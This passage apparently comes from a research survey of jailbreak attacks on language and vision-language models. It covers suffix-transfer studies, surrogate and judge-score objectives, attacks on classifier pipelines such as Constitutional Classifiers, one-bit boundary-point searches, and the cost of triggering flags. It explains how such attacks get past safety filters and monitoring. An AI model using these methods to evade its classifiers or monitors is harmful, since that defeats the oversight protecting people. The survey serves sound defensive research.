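| Maus and colleagues | Picture | Presence of a chosen object | Target, outcome without a filter | 5,000 in the SneakyPrompt test |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Token probabilities | Probability of an agreeing first word | Target, proxy | Up to about 10,000 |
| Hayase and colleagues, on GPT-3.5 | Token probabilities | Probability of an exact string | Target, close to the outcome | About 650 |
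| PAIR | Text | Judge's score of the reply | Target, outcome | About 20 |
| Best-of-N | Text | Nothing; a judge checks each reply | Target, outcome | Up to 10,000 |

An attack that queries the target can still rely on a poor proxy, since the real model can refuse after an agreeing first word. Hayase and colleagues target exact strings, which makes this failure much less likely because a model that gives the whole string a high probability will usually produce it.

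Similarity between the request and the returned picture, the proxy in SneakyPrompt and in the attack by Lyu and colleagues, at least takes account of what the generator drew. Its weakness is the narrow range of the scores. Suppose that, much as in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, a picture that matches the request earns 0.27 and any other picture earns 0.20. Suppose also that only cat pictures match, a block earns nothing, and whatever passes the prompt filter comes back as a picture. The four cat prompts then have these average rewards:

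| Prompt | Average similarity reward | Chance of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 1.2% |
| B | 0.114 | 20% |
| C | 0.186 | 9.0% |
| D | 0.199 | 1.0% |

A policy trained on this reward moves toward D, which almost never produces a cat, because a wrong picture that passes the filter earns about three quarters of the reward for a right one. SneakyPrompt partly avoids this by searching until a picture reaches a similarity threshold, which serves as a partial check that the picture is right. It would still accept a good picture of the piano with no cat on it if the similarity were high enough. If the reward is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise, the policy moves toward B, but while cats are rare it gets little signal to learn from, which is the problem similarity scores were meant to solve.

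## 2024 and 2025: transfer is retested and the proxy loss is replaced

A transfer attack can fail because the surrogate model differs from the target, or because the proxy loss is a poor measure of success. Checking the outcome on the surrogate as well as on the target separates these two causes. For example, a search for suffixes might make an open model begin with the agreeing phrase for 90 of 100 requests about cats. If the open model goes on to describe a cat for 60 of those 90, the proxy accounts for 30 failures. If the commercial target then describes a cat for only 6 of those 60, the difference between the models accounts for another 54. A better loss could recover some of the 30, and a surrogate closer to the target could recover some of the 54.

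Zou and colleagues' 2023 results suggested that neither problem was serious, and researchers kept citing them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) still gives transfer rates of over 45% for GPT-4 and over 85% for GPT-3.5. Those are best-of-four figures, and a single suffix worked much less often.

### Suffixes retested on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how well GCG's suffixes transfer among 13 open chat models. They built three suffixes on each of 21 models or small groups of models, using 25 requests and up to 24 hours of computing per suffix. They scored replies with Llama Guard, which classifies whether a reply is harmful, whereas Zou and colleagues' automatic scoring had searched for refusal phrases. They also subtracted each model's success rate without a suffix,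 so a suffix got no credit for requests the model would have answered anyway.

They began with three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used to produce transferable suffixes. Suffixes built on Vicuna alone worked to some extent on Guanaco 7B, and two of the three combinations worked to some extent on another open model, MPT-7B-Chat. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the mean gain over the plain requests was zero. The test favoured the attack because it used the same 25 requests that were used to find the suffixes.

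The three resistant families, Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, were all trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate example answers were easier to attack, both directly and by transfer. Meade and colleagues consider a transfer gain of about 20 points significant, because most suffixes gained 50 points or less even on the model they were built on.

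Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and those built on 13B failed on 7B. This is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because the search often failed on its own model, leaving no success to transfer. Suffixes built directly on Llama 2 13B gained an average of 4 points on that model, and two of the three built on both sizes together produced no harmful answer from either. The zeros for the Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes are better evidence, since GCG works well on those models.

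Zou and colleagues had left open whether an attacker could copy a resistant model and attack the copy. One of the fine-tuned models bears on this question. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from the chat version. The copy refused nearly as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests on average, but GCG broke it within the first few steps. None of the 21 sources, including this copy, produced suffixes that transferred well to the original. The copy had learned the original's refusals but not its robustness, so it made a poor surrogate. Longer or more varied imitation might produce a better one.

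Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes reliably, but not that such suffixes are impossible. When they published the study in a journal in 2025, they changed the title to *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* and the abstract's description of the suffixes from "not universal" to "not consistently transferable".

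### Images that jailbreak only the model they were built on

Searches over text often fail, which makes it hard to study transfer separately. Images avoid this problem because an attacker can change pixels in small steps and follow the gradient. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models that take a picture and a text and reply in text, including 18 that they built for the study. They optimised one picture to accompany many different harmful requests, and minimised

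L(picture) = −Σ log p(answer n | request n, picture),

summed over the requests and over the models under attack. The answers in the loss were written examples of harmful compliance, in some datasets much more varied than an agreeing phrase. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, scored how harmful and helpful the replies were.

The optimisation always worked, but the transfer results were very different. Each of 30 models was jailbroken in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not it had been through safety training. Jailbreaking eight models at once with a single image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

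| Picture built on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Models built separately | Little or no transfer |
| Eight varied models | Models outside the eight | No transfer |
| One model | Models with the same starting weights and extra training data | Score rises from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model after one pass through its training data | The same model after three passes | Score of about 40%, against about 30% without the attack |
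| One model | A model with the same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
| Eight near-copies | A ninth near-copy | Score close to the maximum, except on the two-stage model |

The score on an attacked model was about 87.5%. Transfer didn't improve when the surrogate shared a language model or an image encoder with the target. Varied ensembles, which had helped Liu and colleagues with image classifiers, didn't improve it either. Transfer failed because the surrogates were too different from the targets. The proxy loss can't explain the failures, since the images worked on every model they were built on.

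Schaeffer and colleagues have no precise definition of "highly similar", and they don't fully understand why two-stage training blocked transfer while extra data only weakened it. They also say that transferable pictures may exist, although they found none. The conditions for success are hard for an attacker to meet, because normally only the company that trained a commercial model has eight near-copies of it. An attacker may come closer to meeting them when a company publishes a model and then trains it slightly further for its own service.

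### Loosening the agreeing phrase

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that GCG's loss is part of the problem, because it imposes two constraints that are unrelated to whether an answer is harmful and that tie a suffix to the model it was built on. (The lead author, Junxiao Yang, is not the Yang behind either MMA-Diffusion or SneakyPrompt.)

The first problem is that the loss rewards only one fixed opening phrase, though a model that complies could begin its answer in many ways. Even after GCG had succeeded on Llama 3 8B, the loss for that phrase stayed well above the range for the model's ordinary replies to harmless prompts (0.04 to 0.24).

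The second concerns the last tokens of the phrase, which often involve only formatting. Suppose an assistant agrees to discuss cats with probability 0.5, then puts the expected line break before its first point with probability 0.1. These contribute −log 0.5 = 0.69 and −log 0.1 = 2.30 to the loss. Raising the probability of the line break to 0.9 lowers the loss by 2.20, while raising the probability of agreement to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.59, so the search mainly optimizes the line break. Yang and colleagues found that models differ in such formatting habits, so optimizing for one model's formatting doesn't help on another.

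Their version specifies the desired form of the answer in the prompt and computes the loss only on the first few tokens. They built prompts on Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 7B using 20 requests, tested them on 200 requests, and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives success rates for a slightly improved GCG and for their method.

| Target | From Llama 3: GCG | From Llama 3: new | From Llama 2: GCG | From Llama 2: new |
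|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% | 18.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% | 25.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% | 32.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | – | – | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 15.8% |

With Llama 3 as the surrogate, the average attack success rate over all targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, but most of the gain came from weakly defended models. The mean for Vicuna, Qwen2, GPT-3.5 and Yi rose from 30% to 77%, while the mean for the better-defended Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4 rose from 3% to 15%. The Gemma result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points around a mean of 10.7%.

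Some of the improvement came from a higher success rate on the surrogate rather than from better transfer. With Llama 3 as the surrogate, that rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, while the ratio of the average target rate to the surrogate rate barely changed, from 58% to 59%. With Llama 2 as the surrogate, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which suggests that the prompts had become less specific to one model.

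Yang and colleagues also removed each constraint separately. With Llama 3 as the surrogate, removing only the constraint on the last tokens gave an average target rate of 14.1%, compared with 18.4% for GCG. Removing only the constraint on the opening raised the rate to 44.8%. Removing the opening constraint therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the method does this by adding an instruction to the prompt. That instruction may itself make compliance more likely, so the gain may not come only from the change in the loss.

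### Cutting a surrogate out of the target

An attacker who has the target model's weights can build a surrogate from part of the target instead of finding a similar model. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a safety-trained model contains something like a classifier that determines whether it refuses. They kept only the model's first layers, added a linear classifier on top, and trained that classifier to predict whether the full model would refuse a prompt.

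They measured agreement with the full model by the F1 score,

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)),

where TP is the number of refusals that the surrogate predicts correctly, FP the number of answered prompts that it wrongly predicts the model will refuse, and FN the number of refusals it misses. On four open models and two sets of prompts, surrogates with as little as 20% of the layers scored above 80%.

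That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Llama 2 refused 707 of 1,000 prompts in one of the sets, so a classifier that always predicted refusal would have an F1 of 0.83 there (70.7% precision and 100% recall). The 20% figure also comes from ordinary prompts like those in the training data. A surrogate for Gemma needed 20% of the layers to reach an F1 of 0.9 on the set its training prompts came from, but about 50% on the other set. Predictions for prompts altered by an attack were also reliable only with at least half of the layers.

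Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran GCG on the surrogate to change its prediction from refusal to compliance, then sent the resulting prompts to the full model. When the surrogate used half of Llama 2's layers, 70% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 22% for ordinary GCG on the full model. Each attack took about 350 seconds instead of 850 and used 14 GB of memory instead of 31. On the same set of requests, ordinary GCG already succeeded 91% of the time against IBM's Granite and 94% against Qwen 2.5, so a surrogate could raise the success rate by much less.

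The improvement on Llama 2 may not come entirely from the surrogate. Its loss rewards any form of compliance, while ordinary GCG optimizes for one phrase, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the gain to this difference in objective. They also count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, whether or not it contains harmful information, so their 70% is closer to a bypass rate than to the attack success rate used for filtered pipelines. The method can't be applied directly to a closed service, because the attacker needs the target's weights to build the surrogate.

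*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) extends the idea to models that accept images and adds harmfulness to the objective. One surrogate predicts whether the model will answer, and another predicts whether an answer, if given, will be harmful. The estimated chance of success is the product of these two probabilities, so an image that nearly always gets a harmless answer no longer scores highly, as it would with a surrogate for refusals alone. The search uses surrogates for the same models that it later attacks, so what the paper calls transfer doesn't involve unfamiliar models.

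### Optimising the judge's score

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the agreeing phrase with the outcome. Their objective is

maximise over x: E[J(y, x₀)], where y is drawn from p(y | x).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers the prompt x with y, and J is again the judge's score, this time between 0 and 1. If the score is an accurate probability that an answer is harmful, the average score is the probability that the prompt succeeds.

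The two objectives can rank prompts in opposite orders. Suppose one suffix makes an assistant begin with the agreeing phrase 60% of the time, but the assistant describes a cat in only 5% of those replies and in none of the rest, for a success rate of 3%. Another suffix produces the phrase only 10% of the time, but the assistant describes a cat in half of those replies and in 30% of the rest, for a success rate of 32%. GCG's loss is 0.51 for the first suffix and 2.30 for the second, so GCG selects the first, although it works less than a tenth as often. Geisler and colleagues show a real case like the first suffix, where Gemma 7B had more than a 60% chance of starting with the target phrase but continued harmlessly.

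The gradient comes from the same identity as the policy gradient in SneakyPrompt:

∇ₓ E[J] = E[ J(y, x₀) · ∇ₓ log p(y | x) ].

In SneakyPrompt, the attacker chose the prompt at random, so the attacker knew the probabilities and could differentiate them. In this formula, the target's answer is random instead, so the attacker needs the target's weights to compute the gradient.

In practice, Geisler and colleagues use up to four answers at each step and minimise

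loss = −Σ wᵢ · log p(yᵢ | x), with wᵢ = Jᵢ − (mean score of the other answers).

If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓, so the search makes the harmful answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four scores are zero, the weights are too, and the formula gives the search no direction. Pass-or-fail rewards cause the same problem for query attacks. The researchers add a small constant so that the search at least moves away from its current failures. One of the four answers is the old agreeing phrase, included as a starting point. The others are a random answer, the model's most likely answer and, once the search has found one, a harmful answer.

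Results for GCG vary so much with the set-up that comparing this objective with the old one across different papers would not be very informative. On Llama 2 7B, the original GCG study reported 84%, Yang and colleagues 50.8%, Geisler and colleagues 32%, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues 22%. These studies used different requests, judges and search settings. Geisler and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same searches on the same 200 requests with each objective. They used GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts continuous versions of the tokens and converts them back to text. The rates are ASR-1, from one answer of up to 512 tokens.

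| Target | GCG, agreeing phrase | GCG, judge's score | PGD, agreeing phrase | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons. Each attack ran on its own target, so differences between models did not affect the results, and this is one of the cleanest tests of the objective alone.

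In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and scored the final answers, so some of the gain could come from answers that exploit the judge's errors. The PGD experiments used a different judge for the search than for scoring, and the average gain was 16 points, compared with 25 for GCG. The searches differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of sharing a judge, but the PGD results show that the improvement doesn't depend on sharing one. Both judges came from the same benchmark project and may share some errors.

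The choice of answers also mattered a great deal, and the formula for the expected score would have helped little without a good way to find and keep successful ones. On Llama 3 with GCG, adding only a random answer to the agreeing phrase raised the success rate from 35% to just 36%. Adding the harmful answer found during the search, along with a longer version of the starting answer, raised it to 56%, and adding the model's most likely answer raised it to 73%.

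The judge-score search does more computation per step, so comparing it with ordinary GCG at equal step counts could favour it. Geisler and colleagues therefore also compared the two at equal running times on 50 requests, allowing ordinary GCG 5,000 steps instead of 500. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better at most running times.

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to derail its own harmful answers. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests when optimising for the agreeing phrase and 23% when optimising for the judge's score. The paper's abstract reports 50% rather than 23%, but that attack started from harmful answers that had worked on the undefended model, and the figure covers only requests for which such an answer existed. The attack on the undefended model had worked on 73% of requests, so the 50% corresponds to about 36% of all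 requests if the attack failed on the rest. The defended model also often produced stuttering text late in its answers, so some of the successes may be of little use to an attacker. Even so, a developer who tested only with the old loss would have overestimated the defence.

### What an attacker without the weights still lacks

Geisler and colleagues studied attacks with full access to the model, partly to limit the risk of misuse. Whether their gains would carry over to black-box attacks depends on which parts of the method need the model's weights.

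The gradient may be the easiest part of the attack to replace. One test on Llama 3 changed tokens at random and used the judge-based loss only to select the best candidate. This beat ordinary GCG, which uses gradients to choose its changes, by a large margin. Selection apparently mattered more than how the candidates were generated, much as in Hayase and colleagues' attack, where a local model could supply them.

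Selection, however, uses log p(yᵢ | x), the log-probability that the target would give a particular long answer to each new prompt. A service that returns only text doesn't reveal this, so the attacker would have to request a new answer for every candidate and have a judge score it. At GCG's usual settings, that is 256,000 queries per forbidden request, and a single answer is weak evidence of a candidate's success rate. PAIR had already used a judge's score with only about twenty queries, but it relies on a language model to write sensible prompts. The experiments by Geisler and colleagues therefore support the judge's score as an objective without showing that an attacker could optimise it with few queries from replies alone.

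An attacker could also optimise the judge's score on an open model and transfer the result. Geisler and colleagues evaluated each attack on the model they optimised it against, so their success rates don't show whether this would work. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect better transfer from a less restrictive loss, mainly to weakly defended targets.

None of these models had separate filters, and a high score from the judge can be a disadvantage when a service checks its outputs. Suppose one prompt always gets an answer that scores 0.9 but is blocked by the output filter 95% of the time, while another gets an answer that scores 0.6 and is blocked half the time. The first prompt has the higher expected score without the filter, but if blocked answers count as zero, its expected score is 0.045 and the second prompt's is 0.30.

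## 2025 and 2026: language models behind several classifiers

Most chat models that researchers had previously attacked relied on safety training alone. During 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI placed separate classifiers around their strongest models, so an attack also had to get its prompt and the model's answer past the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one such system. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The company's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional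 Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries.

### Known jailbreaks in a full pipeline

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether published jailbreaks still worked once a filter checked the prompt and the answer. The researchers collected 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They used ten published attacks on five open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and checked the results with six filters, one at a time. The table gives some of their figures for Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the open models.

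| Attack | Success with no filter | Passed OpenAI's moderation service | Passed Llama Guard | Passed InjecGuard | Passed GradSafe | Passed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 1% |
| PAIR | 68% | 38% | 16% | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 33% | 38% | 24% | 66% | 92% | 2% |

InjecGuard and GradSafe are research filters, and o3 is a general reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers used as a filter. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues was the strongest on the model without a filter, but four of these five filters stopped it completely. Its search maximised the chance that the model's first word would signal agreement, and did not reward prompts for looking harmless.

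The "passed" columns are bypass rates, so they include attempts that the model refused. Combined with the success rates without a filter, they still limit the possible range of end-to-end success. If 98% of TAP's attempts work without a filter and 28% pass OpenAI's filter, then between 26% and 28% must do both. The range is 6% to 38% for PAIR and 0% to 33% for DrAttack.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. This criterion is generous, because their sixth filter, PromptGuard, flagged nearly all of the attacks but also all of the harmless requests. The conclusion holds without PromptGuard, since o3 let through between 0% and 9% of attempts. But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless requests and took about seven seconds and one cent per sample, while Llama Guard flagged 6% and took 0.03 seconds. The harmless requests were deliberately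 close to forbidden topics, so both filters would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary requests.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Xin and colleagues report that Llama Guard detected 92% of prompts, which means at most 8% of attempts could have passed, but they report a pass rate of 21%. The general pattern doesn't depend on these entries. A more serious limitation is that they ran the attacks as published, with a small query budget, and didn't adapt any of them to the filters.

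### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

A cat filter that memorised fifty known jailbreak prompts would stop those fifty but no others. A test with fixed attacks measures how often those attacks succeed, but a defender needs to know how often the best attack within an attacker's resources would succeed. That rate can't be lower than the one the test measures, and it may be far higher.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for 12 published defences. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose a general attack method, such as reinforcement learning or a genetic search, and tuned it to that defence. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the adapted ones. Reinforcement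 learning got past circuit breakers on every request, whereas Geisler and colleagues had reached 23% with GCG and a judge's score, though in a different set-up.

Four of the 12 defences were filters. The adapted search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including PromptGuard, and 71% of the time against the fourth. PromptGuard appeared nearly perfect in the other study, but Nasr and colleagues apparently tested a later version. Their filter experiments also used a different task, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or message that an AI agent will process. A planted instruction can look like ordinary office business, so it gives a filter less to recognise than a request for forbidden information does. The search also received the filter's confidence score, which most deployed services withhold. For both reasons, the 90% figure is a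 poor estimate of how often an attacker could beat a filter for weapons-related content.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of how much computing that took. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand because they had found that automated judges could be fooled.

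Fixed attacks can still expose weak defences, since a system that fails against known methods is certainly vulnerable. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes such a test by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The group combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four commercial models. It called an attack a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons.

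| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

For the last two models, the cost is a lower bound for this search. FAR.AI calls the test a floor, and a search adapted to those two systems might succeed for less.

### What a refusal reveals

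McKenzie and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing which component blocked a request. They guarded Qwen3-14B, an open model, with an input and an output classifier, and set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, which is far stricter than a real service could be. They tried three fixed attacks on this and other pipelines, with many attempts per request. Several pipelines built from existing open filters did badly even against these attacks. The best pipeline filtered with Gemma 2, an ordinary language model prompted with a few examples. The strongest fixed attack never beat it on a set of unambiguously dangerous requests.

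McKenzie and colleagues' own attack, STACK, did beat the target pipeline. They ran it once with feedback from the target and once by developing the attack on a proxy pipeline and transferring it to the target. They had full access to the proxy, which was built from different classifiers.

| Attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline | Feedback while building the attack | Success | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
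| Best fixed attack | None | 0% | – |
| STACK | Which component blocked each query | 71% | 507 GPU-hours |
| STACK by transfer | Full access to the proxy pipeline | 33% | 15 GPU-hours |

A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one of the processors used to run such models. Both STACK results are best-of-40 rates, since each request could be reworded up to 40 times, and the 71% is also the best of four finished candidates. The 33% is not quite a zero-query result, because McKenzie and colleagues saved time by testing the transferred candidates on single components of the target to choose among them. An attacker who sees only the final reply would have to test candidates on the whole pipeline instead.

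The computing times are also a poor measure of how hard it is to attack a real service, where queries are more limited than computing power. Transfer appears to have an even larger advantage when measured in queries, because after the offline work it needs only the 40 rewordings of each request. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a provider would therefore be less likely to notice it.

STACK optimised the components largely one after another, and the results interfered with each other. On the model without classifiers, the combined attack did worse than the fixed attack alone, because the additions meant for the classifiers diverted the model from the request. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that future versions should account for this interference, which would bring the objective closer to the end-to-end one.

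McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in the safeguards of two deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking components separately. Anthropic's interface disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5. They suggest having the guarded model write the refusal whenever a classifier blocks something, so that refusals look alike. In their experiment, an attacker without component feedback could at best have relied on a transfer attack, which succeeded less than half as often.

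### Checking the question and the answer together

When separate classifiers check the prompt x and the answer y, an attacker can disguise each one separately, as long as each looks harmless on its own. Suppose an assistant may not discuss cats, and a user sends it a numbered list of animals with cats third, then asks about number three. The answer can describe "number three" without mentioning cats, so a classifier that checks only the answer can't tell what it is about.

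*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this gap in Anthropic's first system, but that their disguises made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

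Their remedy was an exchange classifier C(x, y), which checks the answer together with the prompt. To save compute, they put a smaller check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. Because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, the probe can be much more sensitive than a filter that blocks requests outright.

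Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions. Each tester looked for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table shows how many methods got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Methods found | Queries by testers | Methods per million queries | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Refusals in ordinary use |
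|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and well documented, but the improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, the last would still have had one or no successes out of the 14 about 15% of the time. The guarded models, the questions and the payments also changed between some of the tests.

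No tester in the paid programme found a method for getting similarly detailed answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid testers had missed these weaknesses despite making hundreds of thousands of queries.

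### One bit per query

A provider that makes all its refusals look alike still reveals whether it blocked a request. Against a strong classifier, that single bit seems nearly useless to an attacker because almost every attempt fails, and failures alone can't guide a search, as the earlier calculation for rare successes showed.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports an automated attack that succeeded against two deployed classifiers. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' safeguards. The attack used only one bit of feedback per query, whether the classifier had flagged it, and no confidence scores, gradients or text from the replies. It produced universal jailbreaks that also worked on harmful questions not used in the search.

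| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score on new questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score, best of 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The score measures how many specific technical details an answer contains, so it is not a success rate. The average score against Anthropic's system was 0% without the attack. Basic additional prompting raised the score from 25.5% to 68%, and the best-of-50 score to 80.4%.

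That increase was possible because the search had optimised only the classifier's decision, which is a proxy. A human-found jailbreak dealt separately with the model's own refusals. The attack got past the classifier, but the answers were often incomplete until the researchers improved the rest of the prompt. The attack is therefore strong evidence that querying the target helps, but it doesn't show that an attacker has to optimise the end-to-end objective.

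AISI used fewer queries than the 2.7 million that Ilyas and colleagues typically needed for one picture without access to scores, and its result could be reused on new questions. Queries had also become cheaper. A thousand cost roughly 50 cents on Anthropic's system and 26 cents on OpenAI's, compared with $2.40 on Clarifai's.

The attack would cost an ordinary criminal much more than a few hundred dollars, because AISI's accounts were exempt from bans and the attack took months to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help, and AISI has withheld some of the details. The Anthropic system that AISI attacked had allowed only one full success in more than 3,700 hours of human testing, which suggests that it was the first generation of classifiers, not the successor with the probe. AISI told both companies before publishing, and both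 have since developed specific countermeasures.

### The price of a flag

The exemption from bans matters because a search of this kind triggers a great many flags. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, had argued that researchers were counting the wrong thing when they reported only the total number of queries. They proposed the formula

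cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, c₀ is the price of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. A harmless upload to a social network costs its user almost nothing, but a flagged one can lead to a suspended account, so c_flagged may be far larger than c₀.

They then counted the flags in existing decision-based attacks on an image classifier, treating the correct label as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach the same perturbation size.

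| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |

Shares of around half make sense because a yes-or-no reply gives the attacker the most information, one full bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the system flags only 1% of the queries, or all but 1%, the average reply carries about 0.08 bits. An attacker who wants to learn quickly therefore has to accept many flags.

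An attacker can trigger fewer flags by making more queries. The paper's title comes from a puzzle with the same tradeoff, which is to find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. Halving the range each time takes about seven drops but may break several eggs, while going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but may take 100 drops. Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to reduce flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though sometimes with far more queries. Their modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but increased unflagged ones by a factor of 350 to 1,400. That is worthwhile only if a flag is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged query.

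Two later criticisms suggest that the attacks would be harder to use in practice than the reduced flag counts imply. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even the few hundred remaining flags are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that millions of unflagged queries also cost something. The formula includes this cost as c₀, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set it to zero.

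By this formula, AISI's attack could cost far more than the fee for its queries. Suppose the provider flags half of the 660,000 queries and bans each account after 20 flags, and a new account costs the attacker $5. Each flag then costs 25 cents, so the 330,000 flags cost $82,500, or 250 times the query fee, and the attacker needs 16,500 accounts. These prices and the share of flags are invented, but *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper on AISI's attack, confirms that the search draws relatively many flags.

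### Monitoring across queries

AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such attacks, since its method can search for weaknesses in those classifiers too. It recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which it calls batch-level monitoring. A long series of similar requests that are often blocked looks like an attack, even if a single prompt from the middle of the search may look like any other blocked request.

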